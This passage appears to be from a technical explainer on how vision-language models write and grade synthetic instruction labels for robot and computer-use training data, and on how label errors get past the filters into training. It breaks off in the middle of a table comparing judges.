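# Multimodal Models That Filter Their Own Synthetic Training Labels, and How Label Errors Propagate

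## Instruction-action pairs and the ways they can be wrong

In synthetic instruction labelling, an AI model writes a sentence describing recorded behaviour so that another model can learn to follow such instructions. Robotics laboratories use it to turn footage of robot arms and human hands into training data, and developers of computer-use agents do the same with recorded clicks. In many of these pipelines, a model also grades the descriptions, and only those with good grades go into training. Sometimes the grader is the same model that wrote them, or a closely related one. The grader misses some mistakes, and the model being trained learns from them as if they were correct.

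A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of observations (camera frames, or screenshots on a computer) and the actions taken at each step. For a robot, an action is a short list of numbers that specify, for example, how far to move and turn the gripper and whether to close it. *Continuous Conditioning of VLAs with Augmenting EMG and Visual Task Descriptors* (2026) uses simulated kitchen recordings with 20 observations per second. Each observation has three camera images and 16 numbers for the robot's posture, and each action has 12 numbers. An *instruction-action pair* joins a sentence in ordinary language to the trajectory, or the single action, that is supposed to carry it out.

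A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images or video together with text and produces text. A *vision-language-action* (VLA) policy takes images and an instruction and produces robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, restricts the term VLA to systems that generate control commands directly, which excludes models that only choose among ready-made skills. A VLA policy therefore has to learn from its training pairs which motions go with which words.

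The computer-use version is simpler. *DeskForge* (Gurbuz, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) used software to click around real desktop applications and recorded the screen before and after each click. A VLM then used both screenshots to write the instruction that the click would fulfil.

### Why models write the labels

Cameras and motion logs record automatically, but someone has to watch each clip to describe it. Most robot interaction datasets have no language annotations because of the cost, according to *Scaling Robot Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Labeling with Foundation Models* (2024). An early workaround, in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (2022), was to pay crowd workers to describe a small set of trajectories, tune a VLM on their descriptions and use it to label a larger set. The 2024 system used no crowd workers and labelled 115,000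 trajectories, totalling 430 hours.

Less than two years later, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Xiaomi Robotics, 2026) reported more than 100,000 hours of manipulation recorded with handheld grippers. An open-source VLM captioned all of it in roughly two weeks, whereas a person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than fifty years just to watch it once. Ordinary video of people is even more plentiful. For *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) cut unscripted first-person footage into about a million short clips of hand movements and had GPT-4.1 write the instructions.

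Human-written labels are often poor, which is another reason besides cost to have a model write them. *MolmoAct2* (2026) cites one robot dataset with only 104 distinct instructions for 39,350 recordings, and community uploads with labels such as "lerobot_test". After a VLM rewrote the labels for the full collection, the number of distinct labels rose from 71,121 to 146,485. This increase doesn't show that the new labels are correct, because wrong labels can be distinct too.

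### What a wrong instruction teaches

VLA policies commonly learn by *behaviour cloning*, which means imitating recorded actions. Take a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of trajectories $\tau$, each with an instruction $\ell$. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the smallest total loss, which Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data*, write essentially as

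$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{(\tau,\ell)\in\mathcal{D}} \; \sum_{(o_t,a_t)\in\tau} \mathcal{L}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o_t,\ell),\, a_t\big)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the recorded action, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the policy's prediction fits that action. $\mathcal{L}$ is often the negative log-likelihood, which is small when the policy gives the recorded action a high probability.

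The instruction $\ell$ enters this formula only as an input, and no term measures whether it matches the trajectory. Training therefore pushes the policy to produce the recorded action whenever it receives that scene and instruction, even if the instruction describes a different action.

*Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that will be useful throughout. A robot picks up a bottle in a clip labeled "place bottle in box". The robot lifts the bottle well, but the label describes a different action.

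Suppose 100 clips carry that instruction, of which 90 show a real placement and 10 show only the lift. While the gripper reaches for the bottle and closes on it, all 100 clips show the same actions, so the wrong labels do no harm. Once the bottle is in the air, the arm carries it towards the box in 90 clips and stops and holds it in the other 10. The negative log-likelihood is lowest when predicted probabilities match recorded frequencies, so the policy that minimizes it moves on with probability 0.9 at this moment and stops with probability 0.1. A policy that predicts one action under a squared-error loss learns the average instead. If the arm moves at 10 centimetres a second in the 90 clips and stands still in the other 10, the policy learns to move at 9 centimetres a second, a speed that occurs in none of the recordings.

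Ten flawless lifts labeled "place bottle in box" are still evidence that the instruction means stopping with the bottle in mid-air. How much damage such errors do also depends on whether they are scattered at random or concentrated on particular objects and actions.

### Five faults

Small changes to the bottle clip give five different faults.

| Fault | What the clip shows | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
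| Wrong verb | The gripper picks up the bottle | "Place bottle in box" |
| Wrong object | The gripper picks up the bottle | "Pick up mug" |
| Wrong time boundaries | The gripper pushes a mug aside, then picks up the bottle | "Pick up bottle" |
| Failed or impossible action | The gripper closes beside the bottle, or the bottle rises before anything touches it | "Pick up bottle" |
| Too vague | The gripper picks up the bottle, with a mug standing next to it | "Pick up the object" |

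Holk and colleagues call a wrong verb on a competent demonstration an *instruction-trajectory mismatch*. Another of their examples is a clip of an oven door closing with the label "open the oven". They distinguish such mismatches from failed attempts, which much existing work on cleaning robot data targets. A failed grasp shows up in the video and the action log, but a mislabelled lift can be detected only by comparing the clip with its label, because each looks fine on its own.

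An instruction can also name the wrong object, and checking for that takes a different skill from checking the action. One sharp frame may show whether the gripper is holding a bottle or a mug, but a still of a gripper holding a bottle above a table fits both picking up and putting down. Objects can be hard to identify too. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), the object labels came from a simulator that tracks every item in the scene, yet human reviewers agreed with only 48 of 50 randomly drawn labels. With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 86% to 99%. The same project had a VLM, Opus 5, name the object in 207 segments without seeing the label. When its answer differed from the label, the segment was flagged for inspection rather than treated as mislabeled, because the VLM can also misidentify objects.

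An instruction can describe the action correctly while the clip has the wrong time boundaries. The inner sum in the formula applies the instruction to every frame of the clip, so the frames in which the robot pushes the mug aside also count as examples of "pick up bottle". At 20 frames a second, starting the clip one second too early adds 20 such frames, or a sixth of the clip if the lift takes five seconds.

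VLMs are prone to timing errors. *Keypose Exploration* (2026) attributes these errors to the reduced frame rate of the video VLMs receive and to ambiguity in the images. It corrects them by moving the VLM's estimated times to the nearest fitting event in the motion data, such as the gripper opening. Where an action begins is also somewhat arbitrary. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) sets a rule that grasping, carrying and releasing count as one subtask, and a new one starts only if the object changes, the type of action changes, or a sustained pause marks a new sub-goal. Under that rule, a lift followed directly by a placement is a single clip.

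Li and colleagues tested how the way video is cut into clips affects a trained model, measuring how close its predicted hand movement came to an object 20 centimetres away. A model trained on clips cut at the natural slow points of the hand came within 9.9 centimetres on average, against 10.5 for one trained on fixed one-second clips. In a separate comparison on the full data, a model trained on their own clips and labels came within 8.8 centimetres, against 14.1 for one trained on the human annotations that came with the videos. Those annotations often had imprecise start and end times, but they also described actions at the wrong level of detail, so timing alone may not explain the gap.

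Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026) report the largest human check of such labels in *ProcVLM*. It covered 92,465 trajectories that VLMs had split into subtasks and described. A trajectory passed if every description was correct and every boundary fell within one second of the right place. Only 49.44% passed overall, and only 33.44% passed in DROID, a large collection of robot-arm recordings from many real settings. The share of correct individual labels can be much higher than the pass rate, because a single error fails the whole trajectory. If a trajectory has five subtasks and each has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, it passes only 59% of the time. Feng and colleagues name missing or underspecified task instructions as a common cause of failure in DROID, and accumulated segmentation errors as a common cause in another dataset with longer recordings.

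In other pairs, the instruction correctly describes what the operator wanted, but the action fails. If the gripper closes beside the bottle, for example, a policy trained to clone that motion learns to miss.

Synthetic video adds motions that no robot ever performed. Some pipelines have a video model generate footage of a robot at work, then infer the actions with an *inverse dynamics model*, which estimates the action that leads from one frame to the next. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that realistic footage need not contain executable actions. The grading rubric in *RoboCurate* (2026) lists errors such as hands that grab objects from a distance and objects that move without a matching movement of the hand. A mislabelled lift can be given a new instruction because the motion is still useful, but a clip of a bottle floating into the hand can only be deleted.

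### False labels and uninformative ones

Unlike the other bad labels, "Pick up the object" is true. A label is *false* if it describes something that did not happen in the clip, and *uninformative* if it is true of the clip but also true of other clips that call for different actions in the same scene.

Vague labels and wrong labels have different effects under the formula. Suppose a bottle and a mug stand side by side, and 100 clips are labeled "pick up the object", with the bottle picked up in half of them and the mug in the other half. The policy learns to reach for each half the time, which matches how people used the phrase but doesn't help anyone who wants the mug. If the bottle clips are instead labeled "pick up mug", the policy learns to fetch the bottle when asked for the mug.

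Uninformative labels are common in real data. In *SmolVLA*, Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) collected 481 community datasets and found commands like "Hold" and "Up", unfilled placeholders, and some recordings with no instruction. Even good labels omit many details. In *FineVLA*, Hu, Huang and colleagues selected 47,159 trajectories from ten open datasets. The original instructions for these trajectories averaged 9.3 words and typically didn't specify which arm to use, which side to approach from or where to grip. When grading a VLM's description of a clip, they count omissions, contradictions and invented details separately.

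Short labels can still be useful. On the easier half of a simulated two-arm benchmark, Hu and colleagues' policy succeeded 71.8% of the time with the short original instructions, 78.3% with detailed ones, and 86.8% with an equal mixture of the two. They suggest that short labels convey what to do and detailed ones how to do it. The set with short labels also had far more trajectories (84,067 versus 5,872), so some of the benefit of mixing may come from the extra motion data.

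Whether a label is too vague depends on what else the policy receives. In one experiment, *Continuous Conditioning of VLAs* deliberately uses the same instruction, "Pick the object and place it.", for all 16 tasks, but the camera images highlight the target object in green and its destination in blue. Without the colours, the instruction would not specify which object to pick.

Gurbuz and colleagues' pipeline for desktop clicks requires that a reader can identify the target from the instruction and the screenshot taken before the click. "Click the button" is accurate but fails this requirement on a screen with thirty buttons. Human auditors judged 97.8% of a sample of the resulting instructions sound. The difference between this figure and the 49.44% in *ProcVLM* is weak evidence about the labelling models, because a click is a single action with a known target and doesn't need to be divided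 into subtasks.

### Generator, judge, filter and downstream model

Four roles recur in these pipelines. The *generator* is the model that writes the synthetic instruction, the action, or both. The *judge* scores each pair for correctness or quality. The *filter* is the rule that uses those scores to keep the pair, drop it, or give it less weight. The *downstream model*, here usually a VLA policy, trains on whatever the filter keeps.

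All four appear in the *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026), on a policy for humanoid robots. Video models generate clips from starting images that existing datasets do not contain, and an inverse dynamics model supplies the actions. Google's Gemini then judges whether the robot follows the instruction, using 16 frames of each clip, and whether the motion is plausible, using 8 frames. The surviving clips go into the policy's training data.

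The first score can help detect wrong verbs and wrong objects, and the second can help detect impossible motion. A vague instruction such as "pick up the object" could score well on both, because it correctly describes a robot picking up a bottle. Small timing errors may also go undetected, because 16 frames spread over an eight-second clip are about half a second apart.

A generator given a few frames of the bottle clip, in which a hand lifts a bottle with an open box in view, may well write "place bottle in box", because that is what usually comes next. To reject the pair, the judge has to detect that the bottle never reaches the box. *RoboCurate* includes one prompt for judging whether a video demonstrates its instruction and another for writing a new instruction based on the frames. If the same model does both, whatever made it mistake the lift for a placement can cause the same mistake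 when it judges the pair.

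## How generator-judge pipelines make and grade the pairs

A pipeline can describe existing behaviour, invent an instruction and have a model carry it out, or take a moment from a recording and invent something else that could have happened next. These methods produce different mistakes and give the judge different evidence.

*Hindsight labelling* starts from the recording. A VLM receives a clip of a gripper lifting a bottle and writes "pick up bottle". The motion really happened, so the main risk is a wrong description.

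*Task-driven synthesis* starts from the instruction. A model receives a picture of the scene and invents a task, such as "place bottle in box". A model, often the same one, then attempts it. The pair can be wrong even when the instruction is sensible, because the attempt may fail.

*Counterfactual labelling* starts from a single frame, such as one where the gripper is about to reach a bottle and a mug is also within reach. A VLM writes an instruction that the robot could have followed from there, such as "pick up mug", and another model generates the matching motion. No robot performs this motion during labelling, so no video shows whether the gripper would have reached the mug.

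### OS-Genesis: one model in every role

*OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used a five-step pipeline that combined hindsight labelling with task-driven synthesis to make training data for agents that operate phones and websites.

1. A script clicks, types and scrolls through apps in an Android emulator and websites in a Chrome browser. It follows fixed rules, except that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, makes up the text for input fields. Each action yields a triple $\langle s_{\text{pre}}, a, s_{\text{post}} \rangle$: the screen before, the action, and the screen after.
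2. GPT-4o receives the triple, with a red box around the element that the script used, and writes a low-level instruction such as "click the dropdown to display options".
3. GPT-4o then proposes a larger goal that this step could belong to, such as "configure application settings". This is the high-level instruction.
4. GPT-4o tries to carry out the high-level instruction in the live app or website, which produces a complete trajectory.
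5. GPT-4o scores the trajectory from 1 to 5 for how fully it completes the task and how coherent its steps are.

The scripted clicks are mainly a way to discover what an app can do. The high-level instruction covers much more than the click that prompted it, and the trajectory used for training comes from step 4.

In step 5, the judge receives the high-level instruction, a text record of every step in the trajectory, and the last three screenshots. Trajectories average 6.4 steps, so for the earlier steps the judge typically has only the text that GPT-4o wrote while acting. Suppose the task is to mark an avocado toast recipe as a favourite, and the agent opens the wrong recipe but records that it opened the right one. The judge can catch the mistake if the title is still visible in one of the last three screenshots, but otherwise it has to rely on the agent's incorrect record.

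The scores determine how often training uses each trajectory. For trajectory $g_i$ with score $R_i$, the probability of drawing it at a given training step is

$$P(g_i) = \frac{R_i}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k}$$

If three trajectories have scores of 5, 3 and 1, the scores add up to 9, so the probabilities are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, or about 56%, 33% and 11%. The scoring guidelines define a 1 as complete failure at the task, yet this trajectory still supplies one training example in nine. Because the lowest possible score is 1 rather than 0, no trajectory is ever excluded, and the best gets at most five times the weight of the worst.

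Sun and colleagues chose this rule because incomplete trajectories make up a large part of the data and still contain useful exploration. These trajectories are useful partly because the training method uses every trajectory twice, once to teach the agent which step to take towards a high-level goal and once to teach it which action carries out a low-level instruction. If the agent opens a dropdown that has nothing to do with its goal, that step is a bad example of planning, but the instruction "click the dropdown" still correctly describes the action.

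An ablation fits this explanation. The researchers compared score-weighted sampling with using all trajectories equally and with keeping only the complete ones. Weighted sampling helped most on tests where the agent has to plan from a high-level goal. Keeping only complete trajectories brought slight gains on those tests but made the agent worse at following low-level instructions.

The score reflects more than whether the instruction matches the behaviour, because GPT-4o is also prompted to consider a higher score for a valuable attempt at a complex task, even if the attempt falls short. To check the scores, Sun and colleagues had human annotators grade 100 web and mobile trajectories under the same guidelines. The Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two graders rank the same items and equals 1 when the rankings are identical, was 0.813 for mobile and 0.798 for web. This is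 good agreement about order, but the correlation would be just as high if GPT-4o gave every trajectory one point too many, so it doesn't measure how many failed trajectories get a 4 or 5.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from a different developer, also judged 200 trajectories. Its scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.788 for web and 0.729 for mobile. The pipeline therefore doesn't need GPT-4o to grade its own work, although GPT-4o did so in the main experiments.

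The benchmark gains were large for 2024, though the models are now long out of date. On AndroidWorld, a set of tasks on a simulated phone, a Qwen2-VL-7B agent trained on 1,000 OS-Genesis trajectories succeeded 17.41% of the time. The best task-driven alternative reached 9.82% with 1,500 trajectories, and an agent running on GPT-4o reached 23.70%. On the web benchmark WebArena, the OS-Genesis-trained Qwen2-VL-7B agent reached 10.79%, against 7.05% for the better of the two task-driven alternatives.

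In another comparison, GPT-4o carried out 500 tasks written by people, and agents trained on the results did worse than agents trained on an equal amount of OS-Genesis data. Sun and colleagues suggest that tasks written in advance do not always fit the state of the app, and that the model may misinterpret them. Instructions derived from clicks in the live app are less likely to involve something that isn't there.

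### HATS: checking an instruction by replaying it

OS-Genesis writes each instruction once. In *HATS*, Shao, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that instructions written this way often leave out context the agent needs. A plus icon may add an alarm on one screen and a timer on another, so "tap plus to add an item" is not enough. Their pipeline tests an instruction by having an agent follow it and comparing the result with the original recording.

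Exploration first produces a recorded sequence of actions, $A$. A VLM writes an instruction for it, and an agent follows this instruction from the same starting screen, producing a new sequence, $B$. The pipeline then calculates the share of the original actions that the replay reproduced:

$$R(A,B) = \frac{\text{number of actions in } A \text{ with an equivalent in } B}{\text{number of actions in } A}$$

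If $R$ is at least 0.7 and the replay runs properly, the pipeline stores the instruction with $B$. Otherwise, the VLM adds the missing context to the instruction and the agent tries again. The pipeline discards the pair after a fixed number of failed attempts.

Suppose the recording has five actions: open the clock app, choose the alarm tab, tap plus, set 7:00, and save. Given the instruction "add a new item", the agent opens the app and taps plus on the wrong tab. Only opening the app counts as equivalent, so $R$ is 0.2. When the instruction is rewritten as "set an alarm for 7:00 in the clock app", the agent reproduces all five actions and $R$ is 1.

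If the agent does everything except save, $R$ is 0.8, which still passes the threshold. Unless the separate check on the replay catches the problem, the training data will then pair an instruction to set an alarm with a trajectory that doesn't set one. $R$ also doesn't penalize extra actions, so an agent that saves the alarm and then deletes it would score 1. Shao and colleagues tried the reverse measure, the share of actions in $B$ with an equivalent in $A$, which does penalize extra actions. It led to a worse agent, with a success rate of 36.0% on a 20-task subset of AndroidWorld, compared with 50.8% using $R$. They conclude that missing steps are the main problem.

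A VLM still decides whether two actions are equivalent. But this is a narrower judgment than rating a whole trajectory from 1 to 5, and it is based on what happened when an agent followed the instruction in a working app.

Rewriting took more than one round to pay off:

| Instruction | Average $R$ | Success rate of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Written once | 0.26 | 16.00% |
| After round 1 | 0.19 | 15.56% |
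| After round 2 | 0.29 | 21.43% |
| After round 3 | 0.40 | 23.07% |

Results got slightly worse after the first round. Even after the third, the average was 0.40, so at most 57% of these instructions can have reached the 0.7 threshold; a larger share would have pushed the average higher. A replay test this strict discards many pairs, and it is resource-intensive because every attempt requires a full run through the app.

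The pipeline also uses $R$ to guide its search for new recordings. Its reward for exploration is $1/(R + 0.01)$, which is about 3.8 when $R$ is 0.25 and about 1 when $R$ is 1, so it returns more often to parts of an app that are hard to describe. Shao and colleagues estimate that over 70% of the recordings from unguided exploration consist of trivial actions, such as opening a menu.

With both changes, a Qwen2-VL-7B agent succeeded on 24.35% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 11.50% for the released OS-Genesis agent. OS-Genesis had reported 17.41% for its own agent and 23.70% for the GPT-4o agent, which scored 45.22% in the new tests. Test conditions evidently differ a great deal between the two papers, so only comparisons within the same paper mean much.

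### Selecting and splitting labels for robot recordings

DIAL, the 2022 system from *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, selects its labels from a list. It uses CLIP, a model that converts images and sentences into lists of numbers, so that an image's numbers are close to those of a sentence describing it. DIAL tuned CLIP on 5,600 crowd-sourced descriptions, then used it to compare the first and last frames of each of 80,000 robot recordings with 18,719 candidate instructions. Crowd workers wrote some of the candidates, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote others.

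For each recording, DIAL converts the closeness $d$ of each candidate $\ell$ into a probability:

$$P(\ell \mid s_0, s_T) = \frac{e^{d(\ell)/\alpha}}{\sum_{\ell'} e^{d(\ell')/\alpha}}$$

Here $s_0$ and $s_T$ are the first and last frames, and $\alpha$ controls how sharply the probability favours the closest match. The ranking that selects a label also serves as its grade, so the generator and judge are the same calculation. A *top-k* rule keeps the $k$ best candidates for each recording. A *minimum-probability* rule keeps every candidate above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, a recording can have between zero and five labels, because the probabilities sum to 1.

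Human raters checked the labels, and each resulting policy then attempted instructions that had not appeared in training:

| Rule | Labels kept | Labels correct | Robot success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added labels | 0 | – | 42.5% |
| Best 10 | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |
| Best 3 | 240,000 | 65.3% | 48.8% |
| Best 1 | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| Probability at least 0.1 | 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| Probability at least 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
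| Probability at least 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |

The robot performed worse with either of the two least accurate label sets than with no added labels, even though those sets were large. The ranking among the stricter rules is less certain because, with 80 trials per policy, the difference between 60.0% and 56.3% is only three trials.

Keeping only the top-ranked label for each recording gave almost the same accuracy as keeping every label with a probability of at least 0.2, but the success rate was 50.0% with the first rule and 60.0% with the second. That difference could be partly chance. It may also arise because a top-k rule gives every recording a label, even when no candidate describes it well. Neither rule can detect errors about what happened between the first and last frames, because CLIP doesn't receive the frames in between.

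Kuramshin and colleagues dropped both the candidate list and the tuning. Their system, TREAD, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google VLM, to break long demonstrations into short ones. Gemini first receives the original instruction and the opening image, and predicts the subtasks. It then receives the video and finds when each subtask starts and ends. Finally, it rewrites each instruction in five other ways, using visible details such as colour and position. Results were poor when Gemini had to find the time boundaries without first listing the subtasks.

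The paper describes no judge, and everything Gemini writes goes into training alongside the original demonstrations. The paper's published examples show why a check would be useful. In one, the robot puts a chocolate pudding to the left of a plate, but the final subtask reads "Place the small rectangular object on the table", which loses both the object's name and its destination. Gemini's prompt also includes a worked example whose task is "Put the white mug on the left plate" but whose subtasks put the mug on the right plate.

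With TREAD, average success on simulated kitchen and household tasks rose from 49% to 53% for one policy, π0-FAST, and from 41% to 47% for another, Octo. The standard errors are 10 to 12 points, so the evidence for a benefit is weak. Kuramshin and colleagues labelled only 570 trajectories and did not test whether removing bad labels would have helped.

### CAST: instructions for things the robot didn't do

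Adding more labels to the same recordings may not teach a policy to follow instructions. If every recording of a given corridor junction shows the robot turning right, the policy can learn to turn right from the image alone and ignore the instruction. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding other actions the robot could have taken from the same position.

They express the problem in terms of *mutual information*, which here measures how much the instruction $\ell$ reduces uncertainty about the action $a$ once the observation $o$ is known. If $\ell^a$ is a simple command such as "turn left", and $H$ is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits, then

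$$I(a;\ell \mid o) \;\geq\; H(\ell^a \mid o) - H(\ell^a \mid \ell, o)$$

At the junction where the robot always turns right, both terms are 0, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the instruction contributes anything. If half the training examples turn left and half turn right, the first term is 1 bit. If every instruction makes clear which turn to take, the second term is 0, and the instruction contributes 1 bit. But if 30% of the instructions give the wrong turn, the second term rises to 0.88 bits, which leaves only 0.12 bits.

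For wheeled robots, CAST cuts existing recordings into simple segments, such as "turn left" or "go forward", based on how sharply the robot turns and how far it travels. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes hindsight labels for the recordings. At the boundary between two segments, it also proposes an alternative instruction, such as "turn right at the orange table", and the simple command that would begin to carry it out. A small policy trained to follow simple commands then generates eight steps of motion. CAST adds no new images, so the training data doesn't show where those steps would lead.

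Gemini writes the hindsight labels from the images alone, then receives the list of simple commands and removes any label that conflicts with them. For example, it would remove a label about moving down the hallway on the right if the robot turned left. This filter cut the labels from 320,000 to 65,000. Glossop and colleagues don't describe an equivalent filter for the counterfactual pairs.

Eleven human judges each checked 20 labels of both types. They judged about 60% of the hindsight labels and 70% of the counterfactual ones correct. Most errors concerned how the motion related to the surroundings. One label described the robot as moving along a path towards a building when it had left the path. A list of turns can't reveal this mistake, because the turns may be the same whether or not the robot stays on the path. A typical error in the counterfactual pairs was a motion that would probably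 end in a collision.

Despite these errors, the policies improved. In the paper's detailed results, the policy trained with counterfactual labels succeeded in 68 of 135 real-world navigation trials, while an otherwise identical policy trained with only hindsight labels succeeded in 23. The difference is 33 percentage points, somewhat more than the 27% improvement given in the paper's summary. But when told to pass a pillar on the left or right, the policy trained with counterfactual labels succeeded in only two of ten trials, while the one trained without them succeeded in all ten.

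Glossop and colleagues also generated 500,000 counterfactual pairs for a robot arm. With distracting objects on the table, the resulting policy succeeded in 32 of 60 trials, while a standard policy succeeded in 19. (The paper reports 35 successes instead of 32, but its six task results add up to 32.) Without the distracting objects, the results were close, at 35 and 32. This fits the theory, since the instruction matters little when the scene allows only one obvious task.

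### Learning from Hindsight: relabelling failures during training

The robot systems above label recordings before training, but in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a VLM labels a robot's failed attempts during training. A robot told to put a green container in a bowl may put a roll of tape there instead. That attempt fails the original instruction but correctly demonstrates "put the tape in the bowl".

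The method builds on *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy makes several attempts at the same instruction and learns from how they compare. With rewards $R_i$, each attempt gets an advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the actions in attempts with positive advantages more likely. If all eight attempts in a group fail, every reward is 0, every advantage is 0, and the policy learns nothing.

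When the average reward in a group is low, the system picks one failed attempt at random. A VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, receives the video and a list of the objects in the scene, and writes an instruction that matches what the robot actually did. It can answer "Nothing" if the gripper never touched an object. In a separate query, the same VLM grades all eight attempts against the new instruction, giving 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for uncertain cases.

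Suppose two attempts put the tape in the bowl, one is unclear, and five fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and five zeros, with a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The successes get advantages of about +1.6, the failures about −0.7, and the unclear attempt about +0.4. So when most attempts in a group fail, a grade of "unsure" mildly reinforces the attempt that received it.

On simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions, the method matched ordinary GRPO's final performance with about a fifth of the attempts. On a real robot arm, success on the green container task rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, while GRPO reached 22%. In both cases, the reward for the original instruction came from the simulator or a person, so the VLM's grades affected only the extra tasks.

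The method needs correct labels. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions between groups in a simulated microwave-closing task, keeping the videos and rewards the same, success fell from 94% to 0%. Random rewards also brought little benefit, so merely giving the policy something to learn from isn't enough. Removing the object list, the "Nothing" option or the "unsure" option also reduced the gains. A VLM that has to describe every clip will produce an instruction even when the arm only hovers over the table.

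The second query offers some protection against a bad label. If the VLM writes "put the mug in the bowl" for a clip with no mug in the bowl, it may detect the error when grading, and then no attempt earns a reward. But the same model handles both queries, so it may mistake the tape for a mug both times.

### What to do with a score

The simplest rule for filtering training data by score is a hard threshold. *SAMA* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses one to clean data for a model that edits videos on request. Its pairs join an instruction to an edited video instead of an action, but the filtering works the same way. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scores each video from 1 to 10 for following the instruction, for visual quality, and for preserving the original content and motion. A video must score at least 9 for visual quality and 8 for each of the others, so a high score on one criterion can't make up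 for a low score on another. OS-Genesis instead combines completion and coherence into a single score, so a coherent trajectory that fails its task can still earn a middling score.

Zhang and colleagues also run the judge three times and average the scores. If a video scores 9, 8 and 6 for following the instruction, the average is 7.7 and they discard it, although it could have passed on a single run with a 9. If the errors in the three scores are independent, averaging reduces the typical error by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 42%. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that the judge makes every time.

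The bottle clips from earlier show how the rules compare. Of 100 clips with the label "place bottle in box", 90 show a real placement and 10 show only a lift. Suppose a judge scoring from 1 to 5 gives a 5 to all 90 real placements and to four of the lifts, which it mistakes for placements. It gives the other six lifts a 2.

| Rule | Share of lifts among the "place bottle in box" examples | What happens to the six lifts with low scores |
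|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10% | They stay in |
| Weighted sampling | 6.6% | They stay in, but training uses them less often |
| Threshold of 4 | 4.3% | They drop out |
| Rewriting below 4 | 4.3% | They become examples of "pick up bottle" |

If the four mistakes were one-offs, averaging could catch them too. A lift scored 5, 2 and 2 averages 3, which is below the threshold. If the judge gives each of the four a 5 every time, they all stay in under every rule.

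Of the three rules that use the scores, weighted sampling does worst here because it can still select false labels, which are useless for training at any weight. Weighted sampling makes more sense for the long trajectories in OS-Genesis, where a failed task can contain many correct steps. A threshold removes more false labels, but it also discards good data when the judge is too strict.

Rewriting the instruction keeps the motion, which usually takes the most resources to produce, but each new attempt is another chance for a wrong label to pass the check. Suppose a wrong instruction has a 10% chance of passing each time. If the pipeline allows four independent attempts and all of them produce wrong instructions, the chance that one passes is $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%. A pipeline that keeps trying therefore needs a stricter check than one that discards a pair after its first failure.

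## How accurate the judge is, and how many wrong labels get through

When a judge passes one in ten wrong instructions, the share of wrong instructions in the filtered data still depends on how many the generator writes and how many correct ones the judge rejects. Similarly, the chance that a patient who tests positive has the disease depends on how common the disease is as well as on the test.

### Two acceptance rates

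Let φ be the probability that the filter keeps a correct pair, and ψ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. A perfect judge would have φ = 1 and ψ = 0. If a share $p$ of the generated pairs is wrong, then wrong pairs that pass make up a share $p\psi$ of everything generated, and correct pairs that pass make up $(1-p)\varphi$. The *residual error rate*, the share of wrong pairs among those the filter keeps, is therefore

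$$e = \frac{p\psi}{p\psi + (1-p)\varphi}$$

Take 10,000 pairs with $p$ = 0.3, φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.2:

| | Generated | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs | 7,000 | 6,300 | 700 |
| Wrong pairs | 3,000 | 600 | 2,400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,900 | 3,100 |

Of the 6,900 pairs used for training, 600 (8.7%) are wrong. The same formula gives the 4.3% found earlier for the bottle clips, where $p$ = 0.1, φ = 1, and ψ = 0.4 because the judge passed four of the ten lifts.

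Writing the formula as odds makes it easier to see what matters:

$$\frac{e}{1-e} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\psi}{\varphi}$$

Before filtering, there are 3 wrong pairs for every 7 correct ones. The filter multiplies this ratio by ψ/φ, here 0.22, which leaves 0.67 wrong pairs for every 7 correct ones, so 8.7% of the kept pairs are wrong. A stricter judge with φ = 0.45 and ψ = 0.1 has the same ψ/φ and therefore the same error rate, but it keeps only half as many pairs. If φ and ψ are equal, the filter discards data without reducing the share of wrong pairs.

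The generator's error rate matters just as much. If 10% of the generated labels are wrong, a judge with φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.2 leaves an error rate of 2.4% among the labels it accepts. If 60% are wrong, it leaves 25%. A judge that works well on simple clicks can therefore let through many errors in long trajectories if the generator gets more of those wrong, even if the judge is equally good at spotting errors in both.

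### What an agreement rate leaves out

Papers often summarise a judge by how often it agrees with human graders. In the same notation, the agreement rate is

$$A = (1-p)\varphi + p(1-\psi)$$

Very different judges can have the same $A$. Here are three judges for the same 10,000 pairs, 30% of them wrong:

| Judge | φ | ψ | Agreement | Pairs kept | Wrong pairs kept | Residual error |
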